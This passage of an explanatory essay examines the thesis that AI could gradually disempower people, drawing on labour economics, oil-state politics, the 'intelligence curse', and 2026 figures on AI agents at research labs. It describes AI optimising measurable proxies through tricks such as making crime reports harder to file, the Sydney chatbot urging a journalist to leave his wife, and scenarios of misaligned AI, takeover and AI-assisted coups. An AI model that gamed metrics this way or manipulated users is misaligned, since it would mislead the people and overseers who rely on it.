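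People could then be priced out of necessities, as Kulveit and colleagues feared. At $2 an hour, the teacher earns $16 for an eight-hour day. Machines may have made her clothes, medicine and entertainment almost free. But if demand from data centres and solar farms has raised the cost of the land and energy needed to produce her daily food to $20, she still can't afford that food.

At that point people may be unable to find work at all. Korinek and Stiglitz noted that employers might refuse to hire at a very low wage because workers who could not feed themselves properly would not be productive. Farmers made a similar calculation about idle horses.

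In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stressed that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

### Why labour might stay valuable

Many economists don't expect this, mainly because they doubt that machines will ever fully substitute for people. As long as some essential tasks need a person, cheaper machines can raise the value of those tasks. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues from history that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

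In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) offered a more detailed defence. In surgery or aviation, one mistake can cost more than automation saves, so it may be worth keeping a person in charge however cheap the machine becomes. People also spend the money that automation saves on other things. As manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans moved their spending towards services such as health care and education, where workers receive a larger share of each dollar. Albrecht cited research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices, which suggests that people want more services as they get richer.

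Albrecht defined a collapse as the point where no spending pays for human work. To show how far away that is, he supposed that AI took 85% of the economy and people earned at least 30% of the spending on the rest. Workers would still receive at least 4.5% of total income.

His definition sets the bar very low, since even horses never reached zero. In 1956 they still pulled the corn and cotton planters on about 12% of the land sown with those machines. A labour share of 4.5% would also be a huge change. If it started at 66%, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the economy would have to grow almost 15-fold before workers as a group earned as much as before. That would take about 136 years at 2% growth, or 16 years at the 18% their model produces after full automation. Albrecht is right that a falling share does not have to mean falling pay, but whether pay falls depends on how quickly the economy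 grows.

The demand for human company may be a stronger protection. Albrecht described experiments in which exclusive ownership raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-generated art by 21%. The best objection he knew came from the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that an endless supply of new machine-made goods will dilute this demand. Original Coca-Cola kept many loyal drinkers, but its share of the American soda market fell from half to below 20% as other drinks multiplied.

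Restrepo doubted that parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. That is persuasive when the customer wants a cure, but less so when the customer wants a person, as someone might in a priest or a judge. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and found that enough of it could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But they thought people might eventually give up human judges if machines proved much fairer.

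Such jobs would give people an income but little bargaining power, since a strike by singers or priests would not stop the farms and data centres.

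## Oil states and governments that do not depend on their citizens

Most governments get their revenue largely from taxes people pay out of their earnings, so that revenue would fall if the value of human work collapsed. Some oil exporters have taxed their people little for decades, and political scientists have studied how these governments treat their citizens.

### Income without taxpayers

A *rentier state* is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and collects little tax on its citizens' work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the modern meaning to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hussein Mahdavy. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where the money comes from abroad and goes straight to the government, and only a few people do the work that produces it. At times, oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and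 several of their neighbours.

The theory draws on European history. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built their states largely to fight wars, which required money and men. Subjects could hide their income, evade recruitment or revolt, so rulers often had to bargain, and representative assemblies gained power from those bargains. A ruler with another source of money could avoid bargaining. Spain's Habsburg kings paid for wars with American silver and bank loans, and so put less effort into taxing their provinces. In the mid-nineteenth century, Peru earned so much from selling guano (seabird droppings used as fertiliser) to European farmers that it abolished an old head tax. This left the people who had paid the tax better off, but it also gave the government one less reason to listen to them.

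Oil can also weaken the public's position in other ways. Ross describes governments that spent oil money on jobs and favours, or kept business associations and civic groups from becoming independent. They could also spend more on the security services. Because an oil industry employs few people, a country can grow rich without the educated, specialised workforce that might organise and make demands.

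Some specialists doubt that taxation leads people to demand democracy. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could give every powerful government and company the incentives of a rentier state. They called this the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil and minerals.

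Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do a job better and more cheaply, a company has no reason to hire anyone for it, or to offer the free meals and parental leave that used to attract scarce staff. The money that went to workers goes instead to AI developers and the owners of chips, land and power stations. Governments then collect less tax from wages and more from those businesses. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They would treat a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse had begun.

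Spending on people then stops paying for itself. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $2,000 a year for 40 years. If the government takes a quarter of the extra pay, it gets back

0.25 × $2,000 × 40 = $20,000.

If competition from AI cuts the extra pay to $400 a year, the government gets back only $4,000. A treasury that cared only about this return would close the school. The same reasoning applies to roads, clinics and unemployment benefits, to the extent that they are meant to keep people productive.

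People with no earnings would also find it harder to resist the cuts. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone might fall behind a rival that let its companies reinvest the money. Drago and Laine expect that, if nobody intervenes, most people will end up relying on the charity of whoever controls the machines. They think this is avoidable and propose ways to keep human work valuable and strengthen democracy.

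However, governments already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it. A hip replacement for an 80-year-old brings in almost no income tax, but pensioners get them partly because they vote and partly because younger voters expect to grow old. Drago and Laine account for this by giving two reasons why powerful actors care about people: people bring them a return, and people can threaten their hold on power. The curse therefore requires both reasons to disappear, and the school calculation covers only the first.

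The history of schools complicates the argument further. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many states in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies, often after civil wars or other internal conflicts had alarmed their rulers, who hoped schools would teach children to obey. A government with no use for educated workers might therefore keep its schools open to maintain order. But it would have less reason to teach anything useful, and might lose interest in schools altogether if surveillance kept order more cheaply.

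### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Citizens have some influence over a government that needs their taxes, and AI could weaken that influence long before it destroys the incentive to invest in people. In the example of Restrepo's model, total wages stayed at 1,000 goods while output grew from 2,000 to 100,000. A government that taxed all income at 30% would collect 600 goods at first, including 300 from wages, and 30,000 later, still with 300 from wages. If every worker refused to pay tax, the government would lose half its revenue in the smaller economy and 1% in the larger one.

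The workers still pay as much tax as before, so schooling that raises their wages is worth just as much to the treasury. The government would stop funding schools only if wages fell, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations, if schooling no longer raised them, or if there were a better use for the money, such as buying more compute. Drago and Laine's conclusion therefore depends more on what happens to wages than the comparison with oil suggests.

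Governments also need people to fight for them. Britain let local councils provide school meals in 1906, partly because so many volunteers for the Boer War had failed their medical examinations. Soldiers can also refuse to act against the public. In 1917 much of the Petrograd garrison mutinied after officers had ordered troops to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government could use cheap autonomous drones instead of soldiers who might sympathise with the public, and software that searched messages and camera footage could find protest organisers before a crowd gathered. People would still have to build, repair and command the drones, so a small group of technicians might gain the bargaining power that conscripts used to have, at least until machines did that work too.

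Officials are a less dramatic check on government power. A government that wants to strip an unpopular minority of its pensions needs clerks to go through the files, and clerks can delay, leak the plan to a newspaper or resign. Software could do the same work overnight. But clerks also lose files and take bribes, and they can obstruct a good law as easily as a bad one. Automating a benefits office could help most of the people who use it while removing one of the few obstacles to a later government that wanted to abuse them.

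Oil money weakens the first of these ties, taxation, much more than the other two. Oil-rich governments often hire large numbers of citizens, and they still need human soldiers. Ross found that countries with more oil spent more on their armed forces relative to the size of their economies, but did not have more military personnel relative to their workforces.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

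Ross scored 113 countries on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, using data from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's score with its oil exports five years earlier, after allowing for income, Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and earlier democracy score. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

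The damage was greater in poor countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points within five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

He had less success explaining how this happened. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which fits a quick public reaction to a tax rise better than Tilly's slow growth of institutions.

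In a footnote to the article, Ross also reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used a method that relies on changes within each country over time rather than on differences between countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew, using data going back as far as 1800. They compared each country with its own past because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, some of which are hard to measure. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, the graphs were consistent with a resource curse in eight and a blessing in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests on a much larger group of countries found no curse.

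Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that a country's own past cannot show what would have happened without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so.

The theory also has little bearing on most of the two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

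From 1940 to 1980, an autocracy's chance of becoming democratic in a given year was about 1.7%, with or without significant oil production. From 1981 to 2002, it was 3.70% for autocracies without significant oil production and 1.56% for those with it. At those yearly rates, an autocracy without significant oil production would have had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer.

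This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, though it leaves some doubts. Andersen and Ross chose the break in the data after the fact, and the size of the effect depends on the year they chose. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score on a 100-point scale by one point over five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Although they defend the idea of an oil curse, they also estimated that oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, so by their own estimate other things mattered far more.

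Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of political freedom. *Refining the Oil Curse* used the 1973 jump in oil prices, which quickly made several countries major earners, and found little sign of a systematic curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, stressed how much the results differ between regions. The best-supported claim is that oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less reason to think that it turns democracies into autocracies.

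### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It has saved much of its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang had ruled for more than a decade before oil production rose sharply in the 1990s. According to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, his small entourage controls the oil wealth, and most of the population lives in abject poverty. In 2010, 109 of every 1,000 children born there died young.

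*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) starts from Terry Lynn Karl's work on oil states. Karl thought that Norway's institutions helped it correct bad decisions and limit the scramble for favours. But she also noted that Norway was already wealthy, so its government felt no strong need for new revenue. A comparison of two such different countries cannot separate these explanations.

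Oman further complicates the comparison because its people became much healthier without gaining much say in how the country was run. Eibl and Hertog paired it with Equatorial Guinea because both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Oman had a long head start, since its oil money arrived decades earlier, but Eibl and Hertog attribute the improvement to the government's fear of rebellion. Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, and public services were a way to win people over.

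Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who builds clinics out of fear of a revolt can stop when the fear passes. Surveillance and armed drones might end that fear permanently.

Two studies give better evidence about institutions than the contrast between Norway and Equatorial Guinea. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked at 12 countries before and after their oil discoveries peaked. They compared each one with a weighted mix of countries that had no such peak and whose earlier history was similar. On average, the 12 countries ended up 8% less democratic than their comparison groups, but India and Colombia, which were already very democratic, showed no significant change. This is an indirect test, because discoveries usually peak long after a country first earns money from oil.

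Bhavnani and colleagues studied a setting closer to an experiment. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among its municipalities by a fixed formula, based partly on lines drawn out to sea from each stretch of coast. Local politicians do not control where the lines fall, and the wells are so far out that the royalties are almost their only effect on the towns. They compared about 950 municipalities and found that the windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, particularly in places with weak institutions. There, politicians hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns, and turnout rose.

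The Brazilian towns are a closer analogy for AI than most oil states, because their income comes from distant machinery that needs hardly any local workers. Their experience supports the view that courts, auditors and legislatures can stop a windfall from entrenching incumbents. But the towns are part of a national democracy that can also restrain their politicians, and they have had the money for only a few decades.

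### Where the comparison breaks down

Even Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its people still work, pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Its institutions have survived a large extra income, but no oil state has faced the much harder test of a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour, taxes or military service.

Iran shows how much an oil state can still depend on a small part of its population. The shah had spent much of the country's oil wealth on his armed forces. In late 1978 striking oil workers halted exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Fully automated oil fields and armed forces would have removed both dangers. In this respect, AI could make a government more independent of its people than oil ever has.

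Oil states also depend on people in other countries, even though their rulers may not need their own subjects. Oil is valuable because people abroad earn wages and use it to drive to work, heat their homes and run factories. If AI replaced workers in all the large economies at once, this foreign demand from wage earners would shrink too, and governments would depend more on spending by companies and the owners of capital.

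Andersen and Ross argue that oil became politically dangerous when governments took the profits from foreign companies. With AI, private companies collect the money first, as the oil companies did before the 1970s. A government that lived on taxes from five AI companies would have to bargain with them, much as Tilly's kings had to bargain with their wealthier subjects, and would be answerable to those companies rather than to the public.

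It is hard to predict how much AI income there would be to tax. Software, unlike an oil field, costs almost nothing to copy. If many developers offer similar systems, competition could push prices down, and most of the benefit would go to users around the world. If only a few companies have the best models and the chips to run them, they could charge a great deal, and the income might be more concentrated than oil income is now. A country without AI companies could then lose its income tax as foreign software replaced its workers, and gain nothing in return. Its government would be poor but would still depend on its citizens, because it would have nobody else to tax.

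## The argument that people lose influence in economy, culture and state together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose influence in the economy could fail to win it back through politics or by changing what the public will tolerate, because AI would weaken their influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Politics might otherwise help, since a government that still needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to protect their jobs, and voters who fear for their jobs have a reason to demand it. Part of the argument goes back to Christiano, who argued about six years earlier that machines would be optimised for whatever people could measure.

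### Easy numbers and hard goals

*What failure looks like* compares a machine persuading a voter called Bob to vote for a candidate with a machine helping him work out whether he should. Trial and error works well for persuasion, because a campaign can test a thousand messages on people like Bob and keep the ones that win votes. Nobody can test advice about the future of society this way, because the results take decades and people disagree about how to score them. Christiano draws the same distinction between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making someone richer on paper and giving her real control over resources.

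Suppose a city judges its police by the number of burglaries people report. An hour of patrolling prevents one burglary, which removes one report. An hour spent making the reporting form longer and more confusing removes three reports without preventing any burglaries. A police officer might never think of this, or might be ashamed to do it. Now suppose one in every 1,000 possible tactics is a trick like this. Someone who tries ten tactics has about a 1% chance of finding one, but software that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one.

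Institutions pursued numerical targets long before AI. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises Christiano as claiming that machine learning is much more biased towards easy goals than people and their institutions are. The numbers would then keep improving long after they had stopped reflecting what anyone wanted.

Christiano expected people to respond at first with better measures and bans on the worst tricks. Eventually these fixes would become too complicated for people to design, so people would hand the job to more machines, which would pursue some measure of their own. He doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

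AI could also make hard goals easier to measure. Software could phone every household in the city and ask about burglaries, which would expose the confusing form within a week. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers three objections to the story but calls none decisive. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He was describing how failure would look if it came.

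### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six claims. The fourth includes Christiano's concern about bad targets, and most of the others are about what happens when systems stop depending on people.

| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Empirical, with a value judgement about what counts as "broadly" |
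| 2 | They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they depend on people's labour and thought | Empirical, but history rarely separates the two causes |
| 3 | As they depend less on people, both of these influences weaken | Empirical prediction, with oil states as a partial test |
| 4 | Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Empirical prediction that researchers can begin to test now |
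| 5 | The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse | Empirical, though past influence between them has run in both directions |
| 6 | If they drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps to stay alive, which would be an existential catastrophe | Conclusion, combining a forecast with a value judgement |

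The conclusion also relies on the unlisted assumption that machines will outcompete people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. If people kept a few roles that everything else depended on, they would keep some bargaining power.

A chain of predictions is less likely to hold than any single prediction in it. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the last four claims, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴). In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. He argued that it could happen even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. To reach 75% through these four steps alone, he would need to be about 93% sure of each, although he may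 also be counting other routes to disaster. The paper's 2025 conference version has a more assertive title than the original, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. For most of history, people had to think of every idea, such as a song or a religion, and it survived only if others liked it enough to remember it and pass it on. This limited how harmful an idea could be to the people who held it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, depended on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century but shrank to a handful when new members stopped coming.

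The limit on harmful ideas was never strict, since ideas have sent millions of people to war. But an idea that ruined all its believers would eventually have none left. Suppose each believer normally persuades 1.5 other people before losing interest. If the belief ruins people so quickly that they have only half as long to spread it, each persuades 0.75, and 1,000 believers dwindle to about 56 after ten rounds. Then suppose recommendation software measures how much attention each believer pays to the idea and shows it to enough strangers to win another 0.5 converts per believer. Each believer now leads to 1.25 more, and 1,000 believers become about 9,300 after ten rounds, although the idea is as ruinous as before.

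Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes the old limit by taking over every stage of the process. AI systems can write the song, choose who hears it and increasingly act as the audience, as when one company's software reads and responds to another's. An idea could then spread because it suits machines, regardless of its effect on people. Similarly, rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but circulates mainly in dogs and other animals, so it has never had to become milder in humans.

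Their early example is "Sydney", the code name of a chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023. It told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon restrained it, but by then people had posted their conversations with it all over the web. Developers trained later models on web text that included this material, and some of those models could imitate Sydney, a character that nobody had set out to create. This machine-made idea still spread with human help, because people who found Sydney funny or alarming did much of the copying.

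AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies learn to defend themselves against harmful ideas, but slowly. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, about 15 years after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. If software can produce and test thousands of new messages in a day, a defence against one message may arrive after many others have replaced it. People can also use AI to defend themselves, and it is hard to say which side would benefit more.

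People's influence over culture largely depends on whether they remain its audience. As long as advertisers want human customers, someone has to make things that people will watch. A novel that only AI systems read harms no one, unless those systems also decide what people see, buy or sign.

### Why one system might not correct another

Societies have often used one system to repair another. In 1833, after reformers had turned public opinion against child labour, the British Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. A change in culture had led the state to restrain the economy.

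The same connections can work against people. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win rules that suit it and earn still more. The institutions that should restrain the company also have reasons to automate. A regulator that receives a million pages of machine-written filings will want software to read them, and a newspaper that is losing money will want software to write about them. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that refuse to automate to lose out to those that do.

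In a simple model, people recover from a large loss of influence over one system but not from a smaller loss over all three. They start with 100 points of influence over each of the economy, culture and the state. Every year, automation removes 6 points from each system, and each system adds points equal to 5% of its own total to each of the other two, up to a maximum of 100. If a crisis cuts the economy to 40 while culture and the state remain at 100, the economy gains 10 points a year and loses 6, so it recovers fully in 15 years. But if all three fall to 50, each gains 5 points in the first year and loses 6. Each then adds less to the others the next year, so the losses grow, and all three reach zero in about 19 years.

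The tipping point here is 60 points, but it would be 40 if automation removed only 4 points a year. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether influence can be added up like this. The model also includes the optimistic assumption that any influence people keep in one system always helps them in the others.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a more elaborate version. In this account, AI systems draw attention to visible crises, so governments neglect slow problems. Each emergency takes money and staff from the institutions that plan ahead, and experts leave because of constant interruptions. The AI systems keep applying values that people gave them decades earlier. In the simulation without safeguards, the decline in people's capacity to govern became irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions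 and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delayed this to 25 to 35 years.

These dates are not forecasts, because Sahoo's equations assume a threshold below which institutions cannot recover. The simulation illustrates how such a threshold would work but is not evidence that one exists. His description of experts leaving is easier to check, since researchers could count how many specialists in long-term risks a ministry loses after each crisis.

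### Would people notice and stop it?

Each step towards disempowerment may look sensible to whoever takes it, which makes the overall process harder to notice. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that people might also overlook the problem because specialists in one system tend to assume that a system they know less well will solve it. An economist may reasonably expect the government to tax the machines and share the proceeds, while a political scientist reasonably expects prosperous citizens to hold the government to account, but each expectation depends on the other being right.

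The argument has now reached mainstream news. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now, and quoted one who called it "a civilization-scale problem". The article opens with the digital assistants that big technology companies already sell, which ties the argument to current products rather than a distant future. Such coverage makes it less likely that people will lose influence without noticing, but they may notice the problem long before they agree on what to do about it.

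Jedlička expects people to put up considerable resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, since the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's government keeps tight control over the technology. A smooth worldwide decline in human influence therefore seems unlikely to him. He finds an open conflict more plausible, between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

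Personal attachment to machines could lead people to join either side. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions may defend them, while others may feel that machines are limiting their freedom and resist more strongly.

Jedlička's history is better evidence that people fight back than that they win. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. He accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters succeeded largely because studios still needed their scripts. He also concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

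Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain any revolt, but this would work only if those forces were in place before the revolt began. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the moment when the expectation of powerful AI changes politics so much that it redirects the technology. If many people expect to be disempowered, their political response could therefore prevent it.

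### Would honest AI advisers warn them?

People could also use AI systems as advisers. If the advice is honest and competent, a minister can ask whether a proposed law would eventually leave the public powerless, and drop it if the answer is yes. This is a strong objection, because a capable adviser should be good at spotting the slow and confusing changes that people might miss.

A warning helps only if its audience can act on it. An adviser might correctly tell a mayor that if every town automates its services, residents everywhere will lose their influence. The adviser might also tell him that if his town alone holds back, its largest employer will move away. The mayor may then automate, knowing where it leads. Good advisers could help mayors negotiate an agreement between towns, but only before employers had enough power to block it.

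*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. People must first get AI to do what they intend, and then keep effective control while it becomes better than they are at almost everything. One participant in the discussion of the piece calls current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient". Another disagrees, suggesting that *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction and leaves its operators in charge, addresses this problem. They may both be right, because AI could leave its operators in charge without leaving the public in charge.

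*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a harder objection. If a few owners control obedient machines, those owners still have power, so humanity as a whole has not lost it. The post finds no version of the thesis that disempowers everyone, avoids relying heavily on misaligned AI and is about as plausible as a machine takeover or an AI-assisted coup. It therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of looking at those other risks. The exception is a version in which AI systems are partly misaligned but do not seek power, which the post presents as distinct and worth some thought but not convincing.

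Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to reach owners and rulers too, since decision-makers at every level who insist on human involvement will be outcompeted by those who don't. For everyone to lose power, though, this competition has to continue until no person is left in charge. As Christiano asked Critch, why would a loyal machine not tell its owner what was happening? The claim that most people could lose influence is much easier to defend. Someone without shares or a job would be in much the same position whether power had gone to machines or to a few hundred shareholders, except that shareholders can be taxed, sued or persuaded.

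### Were institutions serving people before AI?

A 2026 objection to the argument's starting point is that American institutions may have drifted away from people's interests long before AI, which would leave the public less able to notice and resist further decline. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. They found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

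Their finding is less stark than it sounds. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien later looked at the same questions and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In a footnote, they say they do not regard existing institutions as just or as fully satisfying people's preferences. They claim only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it.

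This answers the charge of complacency, but Gilens and Page's finding raises another problem. American companies and governments needed workers and taxpayers between 1981 and 2002. If policy often ignored those people anyway, being needed gave them less influence than the argument suggests. Being needed may still have protected their welfare, since life expectancy in the United States rose by about three years over the same period.

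### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lose enough influence may become unable to feed or protect themselves. But they count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an "existential catastrophe", so their conclusion could be true even if everyone remained alive and comfortable. Humanity would go extinct only if machines also used up something people need to live and nobody able to prevent this cared enough to do so.

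Jedlička notes that they liken people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison is odd, since farmers keep cattle because they need them. People in this scenario would be more like horses after tractors arrived, when farms no longer needed their work.

The share of available resources needed to keep people alive depends on how far the machine economy has expanded. A person runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so 8 billion people need roughly 0.8 terawatts. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 200,000 times as much. An economy that could collect energy throughout the solar system would need only a tiny share of it to feed everyone. But farming now takes up almost half of the world's habitable land, because crops turn so little sunlight into food. A machine economy confined to the Earth could gain a great deal of energy by covering those fields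 with solar panels, so the danger to people would be greatest before it expanded into space.

Even then, somebody would have to outbid or evict the people living on that land, and every owner, government and machine that could afford to feed them would have to refuse. The six claims explain why people might be unable to insist on being fed, but give much less reason to think that nobody would choose to feed them.

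## How far employers still need people in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to employers only to the extent that their need for people declines. That decline should happen first at the AI laboratories, because they get the newest models before anyone else and do nearly all their work on computers.

### Research and code at the AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use *agents*, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

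Coding agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of the work, because somebody has to check which tasks it got right. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks that would take her three hours each, or 300 hours in total. She spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures herself. The work then takes her 113 hours if the agent succeeds 79% of the time, 212 hours at 46% and 275 hours at 25%. If each check took an hour, using the 25% agent would take her 25 hours longer than doing everything herself.

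The rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed. A laboratory's average could rise without any improvement in its agents if researchers delegated more of the tasks that already had high rates. For example, the two rates above would average 36% if a fifth of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, and 47% if two-fifths were monitoring. Better models probably explain part of OpenAI's rise, but the published totals don't separate the two causes.

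OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. For a team of ten, that means valuing six people with agents as highly as ten without. Agents might make each person two-thirds more productive, so that six can do the work of ten. Each person would then be more necessary than before, because losing one would mean losing what 1.67 people used to produce. Alternatively, agents might do the work of four people on their own, whoever else is on the team. Losing a person would then reduce output by no more than it did before, and the company could dismiss everyone and still get the work of four.

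Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and those interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce some of the key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

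Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, which describes code that AI generates and developers then review. If both figures applied to the same 100 changes, all of equal size, AI would have written 75, and only 12 would have gone ahead without a person steering or contributing. At least 63 changes would therefore have been written by AI with a person involved. The 88% may include some very light direction, such as a one-sentence request.

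Claude led 26% of research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes it, in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help |
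| Google DeepMind | About 88% | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to |
| Google | 75% | New code that AI wrote |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude led, weighted by human working time |

None of these figures measures how much a laboratory would lose without its staff. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Faster progress doesn't measure that loss either, because people can still be essential to the work.

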